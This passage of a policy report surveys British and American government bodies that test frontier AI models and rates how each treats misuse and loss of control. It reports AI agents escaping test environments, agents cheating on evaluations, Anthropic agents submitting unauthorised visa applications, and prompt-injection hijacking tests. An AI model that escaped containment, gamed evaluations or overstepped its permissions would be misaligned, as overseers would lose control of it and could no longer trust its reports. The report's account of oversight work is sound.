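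A more serious report followed on 24 September, two days after OpenAI and Anthropic had launched further models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the report, describes Politico's unnamed sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model and that the government wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House replied immediately.

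In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri, two commentators writing in a personal capacity, put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They appear to count from Politico's report to a Telegraph article of 11 October on the restored access, so the institute may have been without some models for longer.

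De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's launch announcement confirm that Mythos 5.1 was withheld, and a minister has publicly confirmed the testing of Argon. The report of the White House request relies on unnamed sources, though the senior official defended the request rather than denying it. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The only model Narayan named in his announcement came from Google, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September.

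The official's account is also hard to reconcile with the testing of Astra. If American agencies had always insisted on testing models first, they must have either finished with Astra early enough for the British to test it before release or made an exception. Either way, when the British institute could test Astra depended on a decision in Washington. Narayan came close to conceding this when he told reporters, according to The Indian Express, that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

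### The letter of 29 November

Seven weeks after the access returned, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about recursive self-improvement. At his request, his office published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November.

The directors begin their argument with the use of AI inside the companies that build it. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, they drew on three years of the institute's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks at Anthropic, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

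At OpenAI, the average researcher oversaw almost six eight-hour days of AI agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only checking would have about 80 minutes for each eight hours of agent work. This supports one of the letter's best points, that danger can arise before full automation. When AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will hand the checking to other AI systems, and a fault they miss can pass into the next generation of models.

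The directors also described a timing problem. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico's account, reports a warning that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only after it has begun. An institute that tests models shortly before release could then be examining an older model while the company is already using a more capable one to develop the next.

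The directors' letter said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary, adds that the directors know of no method that fully ensures a model acts as its developers intend. This lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail. In 2023, the Government Office for Science had found too little evidence to rule out a disaster. The institute's directors instead asked for evidence that safety methods will work, which places the burden of proof on developers.

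In their main conclusion, the directors remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could outpace human oversight and control if development continues on its present course, according to The Straits Times. They gave reasons why progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments.

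The headlines gave that last caveat too little weight. The institute itself measured the growth in hacking ability, but the figures on automated research came from two companies that decide what counts as a task and how much of it the AI did. Those figures also measure activity rather than scientific progress, and much of six days of agent work could go into failed experiments or code that nobody needs. The evidence supports the claim that AI now does a large share of the work in these laboratories. It is much less informative about whether each generation of models will arrive sooner than the last, which recursive self-improvement depends on.

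### What Burnham did with it

Burnham quoted the main conclusion, including its uncertainty, to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons committees. He also went beyond it with the phrase "a dangerous tipping point". According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

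- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then, because the institute's directors thought AI research might speed up considerably during 2027. He gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The directors had already planned draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

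The guardrails on openness and independent checks respond well to the letter's complaints that companies set their own limits on acceptable danger and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to them. The guardrail on control is harder to meet because it would have governments agree that AI will do what people want, and the letter to Burnham had just said that nobody knows how to guarantee this. Countries could quickly commit to that principle in a compact, but compliance would depend on research that has yet to succeed. The institute pays for some of that research through its Alignment Project, which had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects by February 2026.

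Burnham's response included no new legal power over AI developers. The cyber security bill he promised to pass deals mainly with operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers. His government also has to win over an American president who has dismissed international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The companies whose models the institute most needs to see are American.

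### Measuring, advising and the question of powers

Until late 2026 ministers described the institute as a source of evidence. The Trends Report was not meant to make policy recommendations, and Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer given that same month, that the institute's role was to build an evidence base on the risks of superintelligence. The letter went further and told a prime minister where the current course could lead. The remedy that press accounts attribute to its writers is modest, though, because the planned standards are voluntary. The institute has moved from measuring into advising, but it does not campaign for regulation. Its advice had probably been reaching Downing Street privately through Leung for some time.

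The oldest complaint against the institute is that it lacks legal powers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published by LabourList, notes that Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The campaign group ControlAI claims that the government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, and wants the institute to become a regulator that licenses frontier developers. In March 2025 ministers still spoke of bringing forward legislation on the most powerful systems. But when an MP asked in July about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

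That reply works for a medical chatbot or a lending algorithm, but it is little help when a model causes harm inside a developer's laboratory, before anyone outside has used it. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan promised that autumn to legislate "wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the pledges included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

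There is a serious case for leaving things as they are. Engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine them, and a company that must hand over a model by law has reason to hand over the minimum. The September dispute weakened this case, because good relations did not protect the institute once the American government became involved. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would not fully solve that problem, because a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might launch in Britain later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest making the institute less dependent on early access by helping to build a British industry of AI testing firms and leading research on how to verify what AI systems and agents do.

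The institute's independence is open to doubt because it recruits from the companies it tests, relies on their goodwill and binds its staff with strict non-disclosure agreements. Mint's columnist reports that staff privately voice worries about new models, and that many want more government intervention. She defends the institute on the grounds that it has no commercial stake in the results and that many of its staff took a pay cut to join. The weaknesses it keeps finding in the companies' models are better evidence of its independence than either point, since a tester under the companies' influence would have little reason to look so hard.

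Its independence from ministers is less certain. It sits inside a government that also wants AI investment, and the prime minister arranged the publication of its most important warning. Parliament has had trouble examining it directly. In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a Commons committee complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Burnham deserves credit for publishing an uncomfortable warning, but a prime minister who disliked its message might not have done so.

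The institute's rating for loss of control is "urged" because its directors presented the danger to the prime minister as a pressing problem, promised standards to address it, and treated recursive self-improvement as a threat to human oversight. Its rating for misuse is "studied", despite years of tests on weapons and cyberattacks, because in the public record ministers turned those findings into calls for action. The institute's strongest public advice has therefore been about loss of control, even though its 2025 renaming gave it a title and partners suited to work on misuse.

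## The testing centre at the US Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's testing centre, like its British counterpart, tests unreleased models from the leading developers, but the public now learns almost nothing about the results. The centre has had three names since 2023. Developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can measure dangerous abilities more directly. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments, and unnamed officials told reporters that the White House was taking closer control of its staff.

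### Three names

President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under his executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It aimed to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring companies and researchers together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

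President Donald Trump's administration has since renamed the centre twice. The table's wording for the original institute comes from Investing News Network's summary. The later wording comes from NIST (2025) and the centre's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Name | Period | Stated purpose | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Standards for "AI model transparency, robustness and reliability" | AI risks in general |
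| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" | "Demonstrable risks" in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons, and hidden flaws in foreign models |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems" | Unchanged |

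The Commerce Department nearly kept the word "safety" when it first renamed the AI Safety Institute. In late May 2025, two unnamed sources told Axios that the new name would be the Center for AI Safety and Leadership (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). That same week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and promised that the government would not regulate AI, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On 3 June he announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

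According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main role stayed more or less the same. It kept its model evaluations, its agreements with companies and its work on voluntary standards. But under its new mandate, it also had to compare American AI with foreign rivals, look for backdoors (hidden means of access) in adversaries' models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The centre is therefore responsible for both testing companies' products and defending those companies against foreign rules.

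The most important word in the mandate for catastrophic risk is "demonstrable". It favours work on misuse over loss of control, because a tester can show that a model writes working attack software, but nobody can show in advance that a future system will escape human control. The mandate doesn't exclude loss of control, however, since the three risks it names are only examples and AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026.

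The latest name follows from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The next day NIST edited its 2017 topic page on AI, which is now titled *Super intelligence*. The centre probably changed its name between then and 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one.

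According to DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term until officials propose another. The centre has not started to study superintelligence in the usual sense, and its mandate is nearly word for word that of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits. For example, the centre now works on standards with "NIST staff", while the 2025 text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

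### How the centre gets to test a model

The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute, which had roughly 100 employees in May, has more than three times the centre's staff. That implies the centre has about 30 people at most. Its staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models act as people intend.

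No law requires developers to share models with the centre, or officials to act on its findings. Access depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. The new agreements allow the centre to test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

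Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards before handing it over for testing. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it could have carried one out. Removing the safeguards gives them a better idea of what an attacker could do after finding a way around them. For comparative tests published in July 2026, the centre ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic without the protective systems that normally surround them. It left the safeguards inside the models in place, so the results may still have understated what the models could do.

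Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This is most useful when the tests concern weapons, because a tester without access to classified information may not know which parts of a model's answer are correct and dangerous.

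The centre also works on testing methods. In March 2026 it joined with the non-profit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. That could help with a basic difficulty of voluntary testing, since both developers and governments have secrets they don't want to share.

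### What the published assessments measured

The model assessments that NIST published in 2026 covered Chinese systems that anyone can download. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its most recent report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), compares a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June with American models.

The centre judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable freely downloadable model at its release. Its overall performance matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability matched that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about four to six months behind those American models, and further behind the best ones.

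One hacking test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model received a vulnerable version of the software and the fix, and had to build the most powerful attack it could. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the available results, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Other tests examined the model's safeguards:

- **Cyber requests.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests. It never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without an obviously criminal purpose.
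- **Biology questions.** It answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail.
- **Agent hijacking.** Testers hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to make the model work for an attacker. None of the publicly known attacks succeeded, although attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did better.

The biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were accurate. A model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would score as dangerous, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but little evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon. An expert attacker can also remove a downloadable model's safeguards, so the hacking scores matter more than the refusals.

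The centre did not test GLM-5.2 for loss of control. Its closest test was for hijacking, in which an outsider takes over the agent, but OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July without an outsider's help. The assessment also has no equivalent of the British institute's earlier tests of whether models could copy themselves or hide their abilities.

The scoring would also miss some warning signs. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only an agent's final result can miss a serious mistake made along the way. In the Chrome test, for example, the score depends on what the finished attack can do, so a model could score well after taking steps that nobody had authorised.

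Some of the centre's other publications come closer to the subject. Its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a small example of a system doing something its testers don't want. The centre's report on monitoring AI systems after release (NIST, 2026) draws on three workshops and a literature review. By mid-November NIST had also listed new guidance, under the centre's latest name, on preparing for and responding to incidents in AI training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

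### The upheaval of 2026

The centre's troubles began in April, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director. The White House removed him after four days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Associated Press and Transformer also report the removal, but the claim about the motive comes from unnamed officials. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy in Trump's first term, took over the same month.

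On 5 May Fall announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department later took the announcement off its website without explanation. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on AI and security.

Trump signed that order, EO 14409, in early June. It told national security agencies to build a classified test of the hacking abilities of advanced models. About a week later the Wall Street Journal, citing "people familiar with the matter", reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing assessments while they put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross's work, and the article quotes no denial from her. The same sources said the centre was still testing models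 for the government.

NIST released its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, so the halt was either incomplete or began later than the article suggested. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model because they had less reason to keep its weaknesses secret. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the newest model assessment on the centre's page.

Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, also became acting director of the centre, which still had no permanent director in November. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press.

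In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters relayed the report, which cited an unnamed White House official. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff.

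One report describes three officials changing jobs and the other an informal line of reporting, but the two broadly agree, and they come from different newsrooms whose sources included current and former officials. If Lutnick did invite Cairncross in April to help manage the centre, that would also explain how a White House official could stop a Commerce Department office from publishing in June. No official has publicly confirmed the arrangement, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

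### Influence or independence

Supporters of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that staff who work closer to the president could gain prominence and perhaps money. The events of 2026 give them a good argument, because an independent office also does little to protect the public if nobody consults it. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the centre seems to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, however, the decision resulted from a struggle among Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the president's chief of staff, business leaders and others, and the centre's evaluations had little influence.

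Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements about cyber security and biological weapons, or soften the centre's findings to please technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. As part of his evidence, he cited the appointment of the Director of National Intelligence to lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

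In June OpenAI called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities, which complicates the fear that it will serve industry. OpenAI may prefer a technically skilled tester with no power to punish it to a security agency that could slow its releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment whoever ran it. Some people in the administration wanted tighter security checks and others wanted fewer checks of any kind, and a civilian testing centre suited neither group especially well.

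The British case suggests that an institute can be close to a leader and still publish. Jade Leung advised the prime minister while she was chief technology officer of the British institute, which kept releasing results. The American centre has much weaker protection. The White House removed one director within days, officials could reportedly stop the assessments with an instruction, and no statute sets out the centre's duties. The critics therefore have the stronger case. White House officials could already ignore unwelcome findings, and managing the people who write them would also let officials influence what they say.

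Congress could give the centre more protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license independent auditors of AI companies. A law would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish, but would not ensure that the centre publishes its work unless it also required publication.

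### Secret work on misuse

Much of the secrecy has ordinary causes. A detailed report on how a model helped to attack a power grid could teach someone else to do it, and a description of which virus questions it answered well would help a terrorist. Developers also want to protect information about unreleased products. A centre that tests models without safeguards will therefore always have findings it can't safely publish.

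Under EO 14409, the test of hacking abilities is classified, and so is the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers to give it such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the Director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres independently check the standards in secure facilities, while the government keeps the final decision. Experts could then catch mistakes without the public seeing the tests.

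The risk of revealing dangerous details doesn't justify withholding everything, though. The GLM-5.2 assessment included scores, methods and model comparisons, but no attack code or sensitive biology. The centre could publish similar summaries for American models after their release. NIST has also withheld less sensitive information. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium that began alongside the original institute grew to about 280 members and now has a group on chemical and biological security, but NIST has not published records of its meetings.

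The centre's rating for misuse is "studied". Its mandate names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and its published tests cover hacking and safeguards in biology. It may have privately pressed officials to act, for example in the technical meetings Fall held with Anthropic and the administration, but in its public work it measures dangers without asking the government to act on them.

The centre's rating for loss of control is "named only", but this is a closer call. The best argument for "studied" is the guidance on incidents in training and evaluation, the stage at which agents have escaped. But that guidance is about preparing companies to respond to incidents, not about investigating whether a model can evade its operators, and the post on cheating agents is mainly about whether test scores can be trusted. The centre has an alignment specialist on its staff and has done more than 40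 evaluations, so it may well have investigated this in private.

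## US presidential councils and the Super Intelligence Force

American presidents also take advice on AI from councils, most of which last no longer than the administration that appoints them. Since 2021 some councils have warned about AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, but they have paid much less attention to the risk of losing control of AI. In October 2026 Trump's newest group, the Super Intelligence Force, asked for a report on cyber security, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Its leaders' remarks since then suggest they are mainly interested in who is responsible when an AI agent does damage.

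### How presidents make and replace councils

A president can create a council by executive order, and the next president can drop it or start again with new members. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) works this way. George W. Bush set one up in 2001, and Barack Obama's council included Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman. Trump established the current council through Executive Order 14177, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). He signed the order in January 2025 but did not name the first members until March 2026, so the council had no members for about fourteen months while AI advanced quickly.

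Congress can also create a council by statute. A statute usually gives the council a fixed task and term, and makes it harder for a president to abolish.

| Body | Who set it up | Members |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) | Congress | 15 technology executives, former officials and researchers, with Schmidt in the chair |
| National AI Advisory Committee (from 2022) | Congress; the Commerce Secretary picks the members | About two dozen people from companies, universities, non-profits and the labour movement |
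| AI Safety and Security Board (2024–2025) | Biden, through the Department of Homeland Security | 22 people, including the heads of leading AI companies, elected officials, academics and civil rights leaders |
| PCAST under Biden (2021–2025) | Biden | Mainly scientists and engineers, with some technology executives |
| PCAST under Trump (members from 2026) | Trump | Mostly technology executives and investors |
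| Super Intelligence Force (from October 2026) | Trump | Senior federal officials, with two outside advisers |

The openness rules in the law on advisory committees generally apply to councils like PCAST. Biden's council, for example, debated and approved its AI report at an open meeting in April 2024, and the minutes are available.

The same law does not cover a group made up wholly of full-time federal officials. The Super Intelligence Force has two outside advisers, but they may not bring it under the law. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders count only if they have a vote or a veto. If the two advisers have neither, the Force can meet in private and withhold its findings. The public may therefore learn more from the report the Force requested from PCAST than from the Force's own report.

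### The councils before 2025

The National Security Commission on AI was mainly worried about rivalry with China. Its final report, from March 2021, warned at the start that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission thought AI could help attackers design pathogens and break into computer systems, and it asked the government to make biosecurity a higher priority. It also feared that autonomous weapons could accidentally escalate a conflict, and wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

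The commission's rating for misuse is "urged". Its rating for loss of control is "named only", because its fears of accidental escalation were about weapons that armed forces choose to deploy. The commission wrote before anyone had built a general-purpose model that could break out of its developer's test environment.

The National AI Advisory Committee focused on trustworthy AI, research, the workforce and international cooperation. It also issued a statement on existential risk in 2023, so it rates at least "named only" on loss of control.

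The Homeland Security board had a narrower job. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and public bodies. It covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and faults in how people design or install those systems. The board therefore rates "studied" for misuse. Design faults correspond only loosely to loss of control, so the board rates "named only" at most for that risk. The Trump administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

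Biden's PCAST treated AI as a tool for science. The minutes of its April 2024 meeting list three co-chairs: Frances Arnold of the California Institute of Technology, Maria Zuber of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser (PCAST, 2025). They put to a vote a report on using AI to speed up research on global challenges. The report concentrated on uses of AI and the importance of trustworthy systems, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. The council rates no higher than "named only" for either risk.

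That emphasis partly reflected a division of labour. By the time the council voted, the Commerce Department's new institute was responsible for testing dangerous models, so the council's scientists could reasonably write about what they knew best.

### Trump's science council

Trump chose very different members. Particle News reports that the first 13 included Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, Michael Dell, Safra Catz of Oracle, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. David Sacks, who had just finished his term as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The council can have up to 24 members. Its first subject was how new technologies affect jobs and competitiveness, with a heavy focus on AI.

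OnMSFT noted that many members come from AI and semiconductor companies and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk are absent. Some members also have political ties to Trump. Andreessen, for instance, donated to political action committees that support him.

People who build AI systems, or the chips they run on, know things that an outside scientist may not. Biden's council also had industry members, and Su served under both presidents. But executives and investors dominate Trump's council, and a finding that developers cannot reliably control their models could cost many of its members a lot of money. This has been a practical problem since October, because the Force has asked the council to report on that subject.

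### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026, five days after technology leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to the post, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces, the Force's task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. The Force also coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

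Most of what is known about the charter comes from the Wall Street Journal and Politico. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of the Politico article, reports that three people familiar with the discussions confirmed to Politico that its copy of the charter was genuine. Four people from the technology industry told Politico that the White House had not widely informed companies before the post.

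The chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission. There are three vice chairs:

- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering and a former Uber executive
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, who came from Andreessen's venture capital firm
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law

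Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are among the Force's members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The two outside advisers are Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. None of the people named in these accounts is an AI researcher, so the Force will depend on others for technical judgement.

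Under the charter, the Force must report on AI risks, including cyber security, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the consequences of too much regulation. It will look at finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and according to N1, the charter singles out biosecurity and the water supply. The Force must also review how AI laboratories report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. The charter leaves ultimate responsibility for the risks with the laboratories and gives the federal government the job of understanding the changes and enforcing existing laws.

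The Force has 120 days, which end in February 2027 whether counted from Trump's post or from the first meeting on 15 October. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the Force or move its functions to a government agency.

Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that the Force had no statutory authority and no budget. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and a future president could ignore its work. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained to CNN that the plan lacked a lasting strategy with congressional approval (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

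The Force's leaders do have powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Stan reported that the FTC was weeks away from issuing formal demands for information. The investigation may uncover more about the escapes than the Force's voluntary discussions, but it could also make companies less willing to speak openly to a group that Ferguson helps to lead.

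### The first meeting and the report from PCAST

At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report from PCAST on cyber security, biosecurity, "model control and accountability", and other concerns. The White House also said that the Force had not discussed any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Clayton told CNBC the next day that Sacks would lead a risk study, which is probably the same report, since Sacks co-chairs the council. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton also described three committees. Michael leads the one on incident reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will oversee the companies' accord.

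None of the three committees has model control as its main subject. Michael's committee would treat an escaped agent as an incident and Ferguson's would treat it as a possible offence, in both cases only after it had escaped. Work on whether people can keep control of models in the first place therefore falls mainly to PCAST.

The request is still a change for this White House. A November 2025 draft executive order, published in full in Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*, dismissed California's law on advanced AI as the product of a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. A draft is weak evidence of settled policy, but Trump has continued to call warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The council must now examine risks that the president has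 publicly dismissed, and its co-chair is wary of overzealous testing.

Neither NDTV nor CNA mentions a deadline for the council's report. The most concrete follow-up so far is the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, which will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and be the department's main contact with the Force. The task force's founding memorandum, described in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), focuses on misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other crimes. Prosecutors are well suited to that work because they can identify a person who broke the law. The stated aims do not mention the harder case of an AI agent that oversteps without anyone telling it to.

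The Force is rated "studied" for misuse. It has a committee on critical infrastructure and has commissioned work on cyber security and biosecurity, but its recommendations are not due until February. The ratings for Trump's PCAST will be based on its report, because a request from another body does not show how the council treats a risk.

### Does "model control" mean loss of control?

The phrase could refer to whether a model obeys its operators, who may use a powerful model, or how a company stops thieves from copying it. "Accountability" suggests legal responsibility. The White House has not defined either word in the accounts of the meeting, so the best guide to their meaning is what the Force's leaders have said about past incidents.

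In an interview on 17 October, Clayton discussed an incident in which AI agents from Anthropic had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems and to prevent a repeat. He used the case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory incident reports, and said of AI products that hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

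Without Clayton's rule, a company could claim that nobody is to blame for what an autonomous agent did because nobody told it to do it. The rule would also give developers a financial reason to contain their agents. Mandatory reports would help the government notice patterns, such as agents from several companies escaping in the same way.

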